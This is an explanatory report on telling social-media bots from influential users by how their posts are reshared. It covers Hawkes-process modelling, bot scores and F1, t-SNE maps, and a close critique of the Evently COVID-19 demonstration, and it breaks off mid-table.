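# Telling bots from influential users by how their posts are reshared

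## Cascades, bots and influential users

Social media users can pass on a post with one tap, by retweeting it on Twitter (renamed X in 2023), reposting it on Bluesky or sharing it on Facebook. Each reshare shows the post to a new audience. The number of reshares is also a public measure of popularity, which gives people a reason to inflate it. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, in August 2026 X identified about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, some of which were amplifying posts by real US citizens.

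Most attempts to tell bots from influential users start with the profile and the text. A smaller line of research starts with the reshares and when they arrive. *Evently* (Kong, Ram and Rizoiu, 2021) claims that the way a user's content spreads is enough on its own to separate the two groups. The claim depends on several terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech, and on a kind of data with a large gap.

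### What the platform records

A reshare cascade is an original post and all its reshares, in chronological order. The account that wrote the post is the root account, and an account that reshares someone else's post is a resharer. Researchers usually measure time from the original post, so a cascade becomes a list of times, starting at zero.

Suppose that Ana posts a photograph at noon and five people reshare it.

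| Account | Seconds after the post | Followers | Source in the platform's record | Where the person really saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (root) | 0 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Ben | 40 | 200 | Ana | Ana |
| Chloe | 120 | 8,000 | Ana | Ben |
| Dev | 130 | 800 | Ana | Chloe |
| Eli | 150 | 300 | Ana | Chloe |
| Fay | 540 | 90 | Ana | Eli |

The cascade is the list 0, 40, 120, 130, 150, 540. Nobody outside the conversation has the last column of the table. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) point out in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* that X, Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads credit every reshare to the original poster, while Facebook and Instagram give researchers only totals. A diagram of the platform's record would be a star with Ana in the middle, but the post actually spread along a branching tree in which Ana directly reached one person and Chloe reached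 two.

The star is compatible with many trees. Ben can only have seen Ana's post. Chloe could have seen Ana's or Ben's, Dev has three possible sources, Eli four and Fay five, which makes 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 possible histories for a cascade of six events. For a cascade of n events the number is (n − 1)!, which is more than 100 million billion for twenty events. Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) derive this formula in *#DEBATENIGHT* while estimating influence.

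Researchers who need the tree have to guess it. One common method assumes that people reshare from the accounts they follow, and picks the most recent resharer among those. This worked better when feeds consisted of followed accounts; half or more of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts the reader does not follow. DeVerna and colleagues instead give each earlier account a probability of being the source, from a mixture of two assumptions:

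probability = γ × (share of followers) + (1 − γ) × (share of recency)

The share of followers is the candidate's follower count divided by the total for all candidates. The share of recency is calculated the same way, using a weight that falls as a power of the time elapsed. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two shares, with higher values favouring followers. In Eli's case, using followers alone gives Chloe a 0.80 probability of being the source and Dev 0.08. Using recency alone, with a weight that falls as the square of the delay, gives Dev 0.67 and Chloe 0.30. Chloe is the more likely source at γ = 0.5, but Dev is at γ = 0.25. Ana, whom the platform credits, gets no more than 0.10 under either assumption.

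The guess about who reshared from whom strongly affects which accounts rank as influential. DeVerna and colleagues ranked users by reshares received, first from the platform's star-shaped cascades and then from reconstructed trees, using 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week of the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 from Bluesky. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky. At the low end, the two lists of top Twitter accounts overlapped by about a tenth. Who counts as "most influential" therefore depends partly on the method, and nobody has the true trees to check which ranking is correct. Even the platforms' internal data would not settle this. If Eli sees Chloe's reshare of Ana's post, scrolls on and then reshares Ana's original, either woman could count as the source.

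The record still includes the time of each reshare, the number of reshares and the names of the resharers. A method that needs only these can work without the cascade tree.

### Automated, coordinated, inauthentic, influential

In this report, a bot is an account on which software does most of the posting or resharing, whether or not it poses as a human. Published definitions vary. In *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017) counted any account that consistently involved automation during the month they watched it. Rizoiu and colleagues cite a definition under which the software must also be "programmed to appear to be human-generated", which excludes an openly automated weather feed that Gilani's definition would include.

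Coordinated accounts act more alike than independent users would. For example, they may repeatedly reshare the same posts within the same few minutes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to exceptionally similar behavior, whether or not the accounts are genuine. Coordinated behavior is hard to distinguish from independent use because a football final or a viral joke also makes thousands of strangers do the same thing at once. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) notes that the field still has no agreed statistical baseline for what uncoordinated users would do.

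An account is inauthentic when whoever runs it misrepresents who they are. Meta's policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" covers only behavior that is both coordinated and inauthentic, with fake accounts central to the operation. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve seats they did not intend to use at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this under its policy, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook users. Most detection work targets the narrower practice of inauthentic amplification, which is using fake, bought or centrally run accounts to make a post look more popular than it is.

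An account is influential if its posts and reshares cause many later reshares by others. Follower count is at best a rough measure of influence, since a person with few followers who reshares constantly can prompt a lot of further sharing. Any figure for influence is an estimate because the platform hides the path a post takes from one resharer to the next.

An account can be automated, openly owned and influential at once, so simple rules for telling bots from influential users can fail. Gilani and colleagues had four students label 3,535 Twitter accounts by hand as bot or human. Half of the 50 labelled accounts with more than nine million followers were bots, and the long-standing bots belonged to organisations such as CNN and BBC World, which run automated news feeds under their own names.

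Celebrities in that group posted or reshared about 3,160 times a month on average, slightly more than the bots, and some used the same scheduling and dashboard software as companies. A rule that flags any account that posts a hundred times a day or uses a scheduling tool will flag these celebrities as bots, even though a person decides what each account publishes.

Fan clubs show coordination without automation. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years with 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, who direct ordinary fans to like, comment on and repost material about a singer or actor. The organisers estimated that about 10% of a club's followers join in on a normal day and up to 20% around an album release. If these impressions are accurate, a club with 500,000 followers would have about 50,000 people acting on the same instructions on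 a normal day. The fans and their enthusiasm are real, but the resulting counts reflect organisation as much as interest. Mannocci and colleagues classify fandoms as authentic and harmless coordination. However, Weibo, a large Chinese platform, moved entertainment to a separate trending list in December 2020 after fans had repeatedly pushed their idols up the main one.

A troll, unlike a bot, is a person who runs a deceptive account by hand. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, which paid people to post under invented identities, ran two well-known examples. @Jenn_Abrams, with 70,000 followers, posed as a conservative American commentator, and @TEN_GOP, with 136,000, posed as the Tennessee Republican Party. Well-known politicians and celebrities retweeted them. Rizoiu and colleagues call both accounts bots, an example of how loosely the term is used.

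| Account | Automated | Coordinated | Inauthentic | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News organisation's automatic feed | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member of a fan club | no | yes | disputed | little alone, much together |
| Paid troll with an invented identity | no | often | yes | sometimes |
| Celebrity with scheduling software | partly | no | no | yes |

The result of a test for one column is weak evidence about the others. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 X introduced a check of whether a suspect profile is run by a person. A paid troll or any member of the fan club could pass it, because they are all people.

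### Who wrote the post, and who reshared it

Cascades can help with two different investigations, and studies do not always make clear which one they are conducting.

To study Ana, the root account, an investigator collects all the cascades that Ana's posts have started and looks mainly at how other people react, rather than at Ana's own habits. The investigator measures how many reshares a typical post gets, how quickly the first one comes, and how long interest lasts. To study Fay, the resharer, the investigator collects everything Fay has reshared, whoever wrote it, and looks at Fay's own timing. For example, Fay might reshare one particular politician within five seconds, day and night, and how the politician's other readers behave is irrelevant to that pattern.

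Other people's reactions are useful for judging Ana because she does not control them. She can rewrite her profile in a minute, change her photograph and have software vary her wording. Detection tools that depend on text and profiles therefore work less well as language drifts and operators adapt to whatever the tools look for. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (Kong, Calderon and colleagues, 2022) argues more specifically that state-backed campaigns exist to provoke particular reactions in an audience, so those reactions may expose the campaign. An operator who suppressed them would defeat the campaign's purpose.

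Researchers make a related case for studying the resharer's own behaviour. *Beyond Content*, a 2026 paper on state-backed campaigns, holds that patterns of action are much harder to disguise than content, and Mannocci and colleagues describe actions as typically visible and impossible to falsify. The claim about falsifying seems too strong when applied to timing. Fay's operator cannot hide a reshare but can easily add a random delay before the next one. The operator would find it harder to fake the responses of several thousand strangers.

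Reshares are for sale. If Ana buys 500 of them, her cascades will reflect her supplier's automated accounts as well as her readers, and an analysis of "audience reaction" will mix the two. The accounts that X reported in August 2026 raise the opposite problem. Real citizens wrote some of the amplified posts and may have had no idea where the attention came from. Unusual cascades would have cast suspicion on the wrong people, and only examining the resharers would have corrected the mistake.

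### Bot scores, false positives and F1

To find out whether cascades separate bots from people, researchers need to know which accounts are bots. They can check a few thousand accounts by hand, but for a million they usually rely on a bot score, a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely an account is to be a bot. The best-known source of these scores is Botometer, formerly BotOrNot, from a group at Indiana University. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) describes how Botometer works.

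Builders of a bot detector start with accounts already labeled "bot" or "human". Human judges labeled some of them, others are fake followers that researchers bought from vendors, and others are bots whose owners declare them. A program then computes more than a thousand features for each account, covering profile details, contacts, wording, sentiment, network position and the timing of posts. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each learn from a different sample of the data, learns which combinations of features go with each label. Each tree then votes "bot" or "human" on a new account. In the early versions of Botometer, the score was the fraction of trees that voted "bot".

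A score of 0.7 means that 70% of the trees voted "bot", not that the account has a 70% chance of being one, although Yang and colleagues found that users very commonly read it that way. That chance also depends on how common bots are among the accounts under study. A later version of Botometer assumed that 15% of accounts were bots.

Researchers choose a threshold score above which they classify an account as a bot. Raising it mislabels fewer humans as bots (false positives) but misses more bots (false negatives). Studies have used thresholds from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's later five-point scale, and *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) recalculates its averages at every 0.1 step in that range. The errors can be large. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports a test that classified 47% of the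 members of Congress on Twitter as bots.

Suppose that a threshold catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans, and that 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots. The classifier flags 120 bots and 85 humans. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 120 out of 205, or 59%. Its recall, the share of bots found, is 80%. The F1 score combines the two so that a poor result on either pulls the whole down:

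F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 comes to 0.68. On a test set with 500 bots and 500 humans, roughly the balance in many published tests, the same classifier flags 400 bots and 50 humans. Precision rises to 89% and F1 to 0.84, though the classifier is no better. Calling every account a bot scores 0.26 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, so an F1 of 0.7 can be respectable or close to worthless, depending on the share of bots in the sample.

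## How cascades are turned into features of an account

A classifier needs the same number of values for every account, but one person may start three cascades in a month and a newspaper 3,000, each with anywhere from no reshares to thousands. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model of resharing to each account's cascades and use the fitted parameters as features, along with simple summaries such as the average cascade size.

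The usual model is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Seismologists use it because an earthquake temporarily raises the chance of aftershocks, which can set off aftershocks of their own. Reshares can likewise lead to further reshares.

### The Hawkes process

The central quantity is the intensity, λ(t), which is the expected rate of new reshares at time t given everything that has happened so far. For a reshare cascade it is

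λ(t) = sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all earlier events i

Here tᵢ is the time of event i, and the original post counts as an event. The memory kernel φ describes how the effect of a post or reshare on later resharing fades with time. The general Hawkes process also has a background rate for events that earlier events did not cause. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) sets that rate to zero for retweets, because the original post is the only event that comes from outside the cascade.

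It helps to write φ as n* × g. The branching factor, n*, is the number of reshares that one event directly causes on average. The function g describes how those reshares spread out over time, and the area under it is 1. Two shapes are common:

exponential: g(τ) = θ e^(−θτ)

power law: g(τ) = θ c^θ / (τ + c)^(1 + θ)

Here τ is the time since the event. In both formulas, a larger θ means faster fading. In the power law, c sets how long the pull stays near its starting level.

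Ana's cascade from the previous section has events at 0, 40, 120, 130, 150 and 540 seconds. We set n* to 0.5, with θ = 0.01 in the exponential kernel and c = 100 and θ = 1 in the power law, so that both curves start at the same height. At 160 seconds, after five events, the expected rate is 0.85 reshares a minute under the exponential kernel and 0.68 under the power law. Just before Fay's reshare at 540 seconds, it has dropped to one reshare every 53 minutes under the exponential and one every 20 minutes under the power law. An hour after any single event, practically none of the reshares expected from it are still to come under the exponential, compared with 2.7% under the power law.

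Power laws usually fit reshares better, since a few people always reshare late. In *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction*, Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie (2016) tested both shapes and a third from epidemiology, and the power law consistently predicted the final size of retweet cascades best. In *SEISMIC*, Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues found that a tweet's tendency to draw reshares was roughly constant for five minutes and then fell as a power law. They estimated this curve from 15 tweets and applied it to all of Twitter.

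The kernel can help tell accounts apart only if its shape differs between them. Mishra and colleagues fitted 17,146 cascades separately and got values of θ from just above 0 to 2.8, whereas Zhao used a single value of 0.242. Some of that variation must be noise, because a single cascade gives an imprecise estimate, but some may reflect real differences.

Both kernel shapes fit posts that regain attention after fading poorly. In *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, Wu, Sugano and colleagues (2026) sorted about 58,000 Japanese-language cascades on X by their hourly activity over a week. Each had at least 10,000 reshares, quotes and mentions. Three of the seven typical profiles, covering about 31% of the cascades, had two peaks. A kernel that only falls produces a second peak by chance, or because an account with a huge following joins in.

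The branching factor determines how large cascades get. With n* at 0.5, a post directly causes half a reshare on average, that half causes a quarter, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 events. In general,

expected cascade size = 1 / (1 − n*)

This holds when n* is below 1. At 1 or above, the expected size is infinite, so researchers often keep the estimate below 1. *Say, Echo, Do* (2026), a paper on financial news, proves an equivalent result for a steady stream of articles, where the branching factor equals the long-run share of articles that echo earlier ones. In a reshare cascade, an n* of 0.95 means 19 of every 20 events are reshares.

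The intensity formula adds up the effects of all earlier events without using the cascade tree, so Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each get part of the credit for Eli's reshare. It also assumes that all events have the same effect at the same age, so Fay's reshare to 90 followers counts as much as Ana's original post did at that age. Ross and Deutsch (2026), in *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data*, consider this unrealistic for message cascades, where the message that starts an exchange may affect people differently from the replies. Their version lets an event's effect depend on its origin, and they demonstrate it on a nine-person group chat.

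A more common remedy is to attach a mark, a number that describes the event, to each post or reshare. The mark is usually the account's follower count, m. Mishra and colleagues use the kernel

φ(τ) = κ m^β / (τ + c)^(1 + θ)

where κ stands for the quality of the content and β for how much followers matter. At β = 0 they make no difference, and at β = 1 doubling the followers doubles the pull. Chloe has 40 times as many followers as Ben, so at β = 0.5 her reshare has about 6.3 times the pull of his.

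### One fit for all of an account's cascades

Most cascades are too small to model individually. *Describing and Predicting Online Items with Reshare Cascades* (Kong, Rizoiu and Xie, 2020) used two Twitter collections in which cascades averaged 2.8 and 6.9 tweets, including the original. A post that nobody reshares provides no information about the kernel.

Their solution is to fit one model jointly to a whole group of cascades. The likelihood measures how probable the observed times are under the model for a given choice of parameters, and the best parameters maximise it. With several cascades, the software adds the logarithms of their likelihoods and searches for the single set of parameters that gives the highest total. In the 2020 paper, each group consists of the cascades about one video or news article. The group used to describe Ana is every cascade she started.

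Joint fitting assumes that Ana's cascades share the same parameters and do not affect one another. *Uncovering Social Network Activity Using Joint User and Topic Interaction* (2025) argues that pieces of information spreading through the same population are "rarely uncorrelated". A successful post may bring readers to Ana's next post or draw them away from it. Her holiday photographs may also spread quite differently from her political opinions, in which case their cascades would not share the same parameters.

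In *Evently*, Kong and colleagues describe an account by the fitted model and by summaries of the raw data:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Branching factor n* | direct reshares per event |
| Kernel parameters c and θ | how fast the pull of an event fades |
| Viral score | expected size of the account's next cascade |
| Six-number summary of cascade sizes | how many events the account's cascades contain |
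| Six-number summary of time gaps | how long the waits between events are |
| Six-number summary of marks | how many followers the participants have |

Each six-number summary consists of the minimum, first quartile, median, mean, third quartile and maximum. The gaps in Ana's cascade are 40, 80, 10, 20 and 390 seconds, so their summary is 10, 20, 40, 108, 80 and 390. With a power-law kernel, the whole table has 22 numbers. The viral score covers only the cascades that an account starts, while the influence score also includes what follows from the account's reshares.

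Kong and colleagues illustrate the kernel with @BobOngHugots, which posts quotations from a Filipino author, and @Jaefans_Global, an account about a K-pop singer. Posts from the quotation account had a stronger pull at first, but it faded faster. The account's viral score was 7.40, so a new post would lead to a cascade of seven to eight events on average.

### Why the branching factor contains no timing

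Kong and colleagues showed in 2020 that the likelihood of a Hawkes process splits into two independent parts for complete cascades without marks. This changes how the list of features should be interpreted.

For a cascade with N events, and therefore N − 1 reshares, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = (sum of log λ(tⱼ) over the reshares j) − (area under λ)

The first term is high if the model predicted a lot of activity at the moments when reshares arrived. The second term subtracts the total number of reshares the model predicted, so a model cannot score well by predicting a lot of activity all the time.

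At each reshare, λ(tⱼ) equals n* times a sum of g values. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each reshare contributes log n* plus a term that involves only g. Over the whole cascade this gives (N − 1) log n* plus the g terms. As for the area under λ, each of the N events adds n* times the area under g. That area is 1 if the observation lasts until the cascade is over, so the total is N n*. Putting the pieces together,

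log L = [(N − 1) log n* − N n*] + [sum over reshares j of log(sum of g(tⱼ − tᵢ) over earlier events i)]

The left bracket contains the branching factor and the number of events, with no times in it. The right bracket contains the kernel and the gaps between events, with no branching factor. Adding up several cascades preserves the split, so the software can fit each part separately. Setting the derivative of the left part to zero gives

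n* = Σ(N − 1) / ΣN

which is the number of reshares divided by the number of events, across all the account's cascades. It is also equal to 1 − 1/(mean cascade size).

Suppose that four accounts have each started ten cascades:

| Account | Events in all | Reshares | Usual delay | Branching factor | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | five seconds | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 10 | two days | 0.5 | 2 |
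| C | 200 | 190 | five seconds | 0.95 | 20 |
| D | 2,000 | 1,990 | two days | 0.995 | 200 |

Accounts A and B have the same branching factor, although one audience reacts in seconds and the other takes days. The mean cascade size is ten times larger for D than for C, but their branching factors differ by less than 0.05.

For complete, unmarked cascades, n* is the mean cascade size on another scale, although researchers often call it the "virality" of an account or its content, which suggests that it describes how posts travel. The viral score, 1/(1 − n*), converts n* back to the mean, which is already one of the six numbers in the size summary, so three of the 22 features measure the same quantity for these cascades.

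These features can distinguish bots from influential users only by how often others reshare their posts. A spam bot that everyone ignores and a poet with no readers both score close to 0. A bot whose owner buys 19 reshares for every post scores 0.95, and so does a writer whose loyal readers reshare each post 19 times.

The estimate is also unstable for popular accounts. Under the model, cascade sizes follow a Borel distribution, whose variance is n*/(1 − n*)³. At n* = 0.95, the mean size is 20 and the standard deviation is 87. About 39% of posts get no reshares, and one very large cascade can determine most of the average of ten. Discarding small cascades also inflates the estimate. Zhao and colleagues kept only tweets with at least 50 retweets, which was reasonable for predicting the size of popular tweets. The same filter in a study of accounts would give every account an estimated branching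 factor of at least 0.98.

Any information about timing has to come from the kernel and the time gaps. The gaps depend partly on popularity, because a larger audience produces more reshares per hour, and so shorter gaps, even if each reader is as slow as before. The kernel is supposed to correct for this by accounting for how many earlier events could be prompting reshares at once, but the correction depends on the model being right. If a celebrity's followers all reshare directly from the original post over several hours, the model treats many of those reshares as responses to other reshares a few seconds earlier, which makes attention appear to fade quickly. This error tends to grow with the number of followers who reshare.

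### Marks, unfinished cascades and mixtures

Follower counts complicate the split. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, the pull of an event is proportional to the account's followers, and a post's "infectiousness" replaces the branching factor. If infectiousness stays constant, its estimate for a finished cascade is the number of reshares divided by the combined followers of everyone who posted or reshared. Ana's cascade has five reshares and 10,390 combined followers, or about one reshare per 2,100 followers. This rate is more informative than a raw count, but it doesn't include timing. Timing affects the result once the software also estimates β, as in the model of Mishra and colleagues, because β affects both brackets of the likelihood.

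Adding marks can also mean that n* no longer reflects cascade size. Mishra and colleagues fitted two cascades, of 224 and 219 retweets, about the death of the actor who played Mr. Spock. The unmarked formula would give both a branching factor above 0.99, but the marked model gave 0.12 and 0.16. The marked n* is an average over a hypothetical population of accounts, so it depends on what the researcher assumes about follower counts across the platform. Mishra and colleagues assume a distribution in which half of the accounts have fewer than two followers, far fewer than the real participants had.

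The documentation of evently's *get_viral_score* defines the viral score as the expected size of a cascade that starts from a single event of a given magnitude. If the user gives no magnitude, the function uses the first one in the data. Two accounts with identical fitted parameters can therefore have different viral scores if one has more followers.

The estimate of n* depends on the kernel again when a cascade is unfinished. If data collection stops early, recent events have had time to produce only some of their reshares. The denominator of the formula for n* then becomes the sum of the fractions of pull that the events have already used up, instead of the number of events. Suppose collection of Ana's cascade stops at 300 seconds, after four reshares. Treating the cascade as complete gives 4/5, or 0.80. The corrected estimate is 0.93 with the exponential kernel from the earlier example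 and 1.20 with the power law, which would mean that the cascade could grow endlessly.

Real cascades show the same sensitivity. Rizoiu and colleagues fitted two marked models to the first ten minutes of a cascade about a New York Times article, which reached a final size of 219. The model with a power-law kernel gave a branching factor of 0.92 and predicted a final size of 216. The model with an exponential kernel gave a branching factor of 0.997 and predicted 1,603. In a study that collects a single day of posts, an account active in the evening will have more unfinished cascades than one active in the morning, so some of the difference in their features will come from the collection window.

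A single branching factor also describes a varied set of cascades badly, and mixture models address this. The dual mixture model of Kong and colleagues allows several groups of cascades, usually two to five, each with its own branching factor. A separate mixture does the same for the kernels. The software alternates between estimating how likely each cascade is to belong to each group and recalculating each group's parameters from its likely members.

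One account might have ten cascades of 20 events each, and another might have nine posts without reshares and one cascade of 191 events. Both have 200 events in all, so a single model gives both a branching factor of 0.95. A mixture with two groups still gives the first account 0.95, but it gives the second one group at 0 and another at about 0.99, with a weighted average of roughly 0.16. The mixture can thus distinguish a steady audience from one post that happened to spread widely. It does this using the spread of cascade sizes, since each group's branching factor is still a ratio of reshares to events.

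### The news result behind the idea

Kong and colleagues used the dual mixture model to test whether an article's type can be inferred from how it spreads. They studied 102,429 articles from 73 websites. The "reputable" group came from traditional Australian outlets such as the ABC, and the "controversial" group from sites such as Infowars and Breitbart. Reputable articles had higher branching factors overall, but among the most viral articles, people kept resharing the controversial ones for longer.

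For the classification test, the researchers turned each article's mixture into a list of weights showing how much of it fell into each of ten ranges of n*, c and θ. They trained a classifier on half of the articles and tested it on the other half. The best F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.945. A year later, *Evently* applied the joint fitting to accounts. Researchers studying state-backed accounts have since replaced the fixed kernel with neural networks.

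The 0.945 is weaker support for the idea than it appears, because that classifier also read the articles:

| Features | F1, reputable against controversial |
|---|---|
| Mixture weights | 0.675 |
| Simple summaries of cascades | 0.872 |
| Mixture weights and simple summaries | 0.874 |
| Text | 0.918 |
| Text and simple summaries | 0.944 |
| All three | 0.945 |

Features describing how posts spread, without their text, still achieved a good score of 0.874. Nearly all of that came from simple summaries of time gaps, cascade sizes, durations and follower counts, and the Hawkes mixtures added 0.002. The paper calls the summaries "temporal features", although cascade sizes and follower counts measure popularity.

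Hawkes parameters have been more useful for predicting popularity. Mishra and colleagues predicted the final size of news cascades after watching them for ten minutes. The average error was 22% with either a Hawkes model or simple summaries alone, and 15% with both. That task uses unfinished cascades and follower counts, and under those conditions the fitted parameters carry information beyond the cascade's size.

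The news test also confounded the type of article with the publisher's country. Each article's label depended on its publisher, and the reputable publishers were Australian, while Infowars and Breitbart are American. Readers in Sydney and Texas are awake at different hours, and the two audiences differ in size. A classifier could have scored highly by learning where an article's readers lived or which outlet they followed. Using publishers that the classifier had never seen, all from one country, would have better tested whether spread reveals the type of article.

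## The COVID-19 demonstration of 2021

*Evently*, a short paper by Kong and colleagues, demonstrates a software package for social scientists. They base their claim to "disentangle influential users and online bots" on a single figure showing 300 Twitter accounts.

### One day of tweets

The tweets came from a collection about the new coronavirus that Emily Chen and two co-authors gathered by following chosen accounts and keywords on Twitter's live stream. Chen's group shared only the tweet IDs, so Kong and colleagues had to download the tweets again. They limited the download to tweets from 31 January 2020 and recovered 68.8% of them. This gave them 1,566,328 tweets by 919,176 accounts, and 280,336 of those accounts started 423,443 cascades.

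The missing 31% comes to roughly 700,000 tweets, which are unlikely to be a random selection. When Twitter suspended an account, the account's posts and all retweets of them disappeared, so the recovered data lacks the spammers that Twitter caught in the meantime. A surviving bot also looks less popular in that data than it was in January 2020 if most of its reshares came from bots that Twitter later suspended.

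The collection also cuts cascades off at both ends. In a longer version of the paper, Kong and colleagues report that 71,940 of the tweets dated from before 31 January and entered the data because someone reshared them that day. These make up about 17% of the cascades, and any reshares from earlier days are missing. Posts from the evening of the 31st lack reshares from the following days, which affects many of them because the average cascade lasted 18.7 hours.

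The picture shows the 300 users who started the most cascades, about 0.1% of all users who started one. The average cascade had 3.7 tweets, which matches the total number of tweets divided by the number of cascades. Every original tweet must therefore count as a cascade, even if nobody reshared it, so the 300 are the accounts that posted the most original tweets on the topic.

Choosing heavy posters is practical because an account needs several cascades before anyone can describe its typical cascade, and the average starter had only 1.5. But heavy posters are unusual, and choosing them may help create the pattern that the researchers found. Someone who writes dozens of posts about one subject in a day may well be a journalist or run a news organisation's account, with a large audience, whereas software can post just as often with no audience. Among users who posted once or twice, people may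 have been just as unsuccessful as bots.

About 70% of the accounts in the data started no cascade, so the method cannot describe them. This is a serious gap for detecting inauthentic amplification, because amplifiers mostly reshare other people's posts. The account that took part in the most cascades (1,348) was @viriyabot, a self-declared bot. If it mainly reshared, features of the cascades it started would reflect almost none of its activity.

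### The features behind the picture

Kong and colleagues used a function in their package to describe each of the 300 accounts. According to its documentation, *generate_features* (2023), the function summarises the fitted Hawkes parameters and adds summaries of the raw data only if the user asks for them. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers produced the picture from the parameters alone or also used cascade sizes, time gaps and follower counts.

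Follower counts probably had some effect whether the raw data was switched on or off. With it on, the function summarises the follower counts of everyone in the account's cascades, including the account itself. With it off, follower counts can still affect the result through the model. The paper's worked example uses a marked model, and if the demonstration used the same model for the 300 accounts, their parameters depend on follower counts as well as on times.

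The viral score, which the package calculates separately, depends more directly on followers. In the source file *R/hawkes.R*, the score for a marked model is proportional to the account's follower count raised to the power β. With β at 0.5 and the same fitted parameters, an account with 10,000 followers gets ten times the score of one with 100. The score also excludes the original post, so the score of 7.40 for the quotation account @BobOngHugots means 7.4 reshares, or a cascade of 8.4 events.

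A follower count is part of a user's profile, so anyone can look it up without collecting a cascade. To the extent that follower counts shaped the picture, the picture reflects profile information as well as how posts spread.

The documentation also raises doubts about the quality of the parameters. The paper describes fitting one model jointly to all of a user's cascades. But *generate_features* takes its input from *group_fit_series*, which, according to its documentation, fits each cascade individually and then groups the results by user. If the software worked the same way in 2021, many of the fits behind the picture used only a few events.

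With an exponential kernel and a complete cascade of one post and one reshare, the best estimate of θ is 1 divided by the delay. A reshare after ten seconds gives 0.1, and one after an hour gives 0.0003. The result therefore depends on one reader's behaviour on one occasion. Summarising dozens of such estimates reduces the noise, but it describes an account much more crudely than a joint fit does.

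The paper compares the model with a real outcome once. Kong and colleagues predicted the final size of a partly observed cascade by @BobOngHugots. Their marked power-law model predicted about 458 events, and the SEISMIC model about 730. After ten days, the actual number was 472. The first prediction is very good, but it concerns the size of one cascade by one account and is not evidence about whether the account is a bot.

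### How t-SNE draws a map

Each account was now a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per feature. To see all 300 accounts at once, the researchers used t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced this method in 2008 to draw such points on a flat surface while keeping close neighbours together.

The program first converts distances in the original space into closeness scores. For accounts i and j at distance d, the closeness of j as seen from i is

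p(j|i) = exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of the same expression over all other accounts)

The program adjusts the width σᵢ for each account so that every account has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This number is called the perplexity and is often set to 30 or 50. The program then averages the two values for each pair, one in each direction, and rescales the result to give a single value, p.

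Next, the program scatters the accounts over the page at random and calculates a second closeness, q, for each pair, proportional to 1/(1 + r²), where r is the distance on the page. It then moves the points little by little to reduce the mismatch

sum over all pairs of p × log(p/q)

Because each term is multiplied by p, separating two close neighbours incurs a much larger penalty than misplacing two distant accounts. A t-SNE map therefore shows fairly reliably which accounts are near each other. The gap between two clusters and their relative sizes may mean nothing. The axes have no units, and a cluster's position on the map, such as the top right, is arbitrary.

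The clusters can also mislead. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example where the original points are all nearly equidistant, yet the map shows two clear clusters. In another example, data with two obvious clusters and one badly placed extra point come out as a shapeless blob. The paper also proves that a slight change in the distances can produce a completely different map. Its examples are deliberately awkward, and earlier theory shows that t-SNE is good at displaying real clusters. Still, two clusters on a single map are not enough to show that there are two kinds of account.

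Researchers usually guard against this by running the program several times with different perplexities. Kong and colleagues show one map and do not give its perplexity. They also do not mention putting the features on a common scale, which can matter even more. If two accounts have average follower counts of 5,000 and 5,100 among their participants and branching factors of 0.1 and 0.9, the distance between them is the square root of 100² + 0.8², or about 100.003. The large difference in branching factors adds almost nothing to that distance, so without rescaling, follower counts would largely determine any map that includes them.

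### Two clusters, and where the bots were

After the program had placed the accounts, the researchers used birdspotter, a companion tool from the same group, to give each account a bot score and an influence score, an estimate of how much later resharing the account causes. They called an account a bot if its bot score was above 0.6. That threshold came from the 2016 debate study by Rizoiu and colleagues, who found that bots were more influential than people.

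Kong and colleagues saw "two obvious clusters", with less influential users at the top right and highly influential ones at the bottom left. Most of the bots were in the less influential cluster, and accounts with high influence scores were less likely to be bots.

The division by influence is close to inevitable, because Birdspotter estimates influence from the reshares in the same collection of tweets that supplied the features. An account whose posts regularly get hundreds of reshares will have large cascades, a high branching factor and a high influence score. Apart from the credit that the influence score gives for resharing, the features and the score measure much the same thing, so their agreement is mainly a check that the software works.

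The position of the bots is more interesting, but the paper gives no counts. It does not report how many of the 300 were bots, how many accounts were in each cluster, or how many bots were on the influential side. Without those figures, "most bots are in this cluster" is easy to misread as "most accounts in this cluster are bots". Suppose that the numbers were as follows:

| Cluster | Bots | Other accounts | Total |
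|---|---|---|---|
| Less influential | 32 | 168 | 200 |
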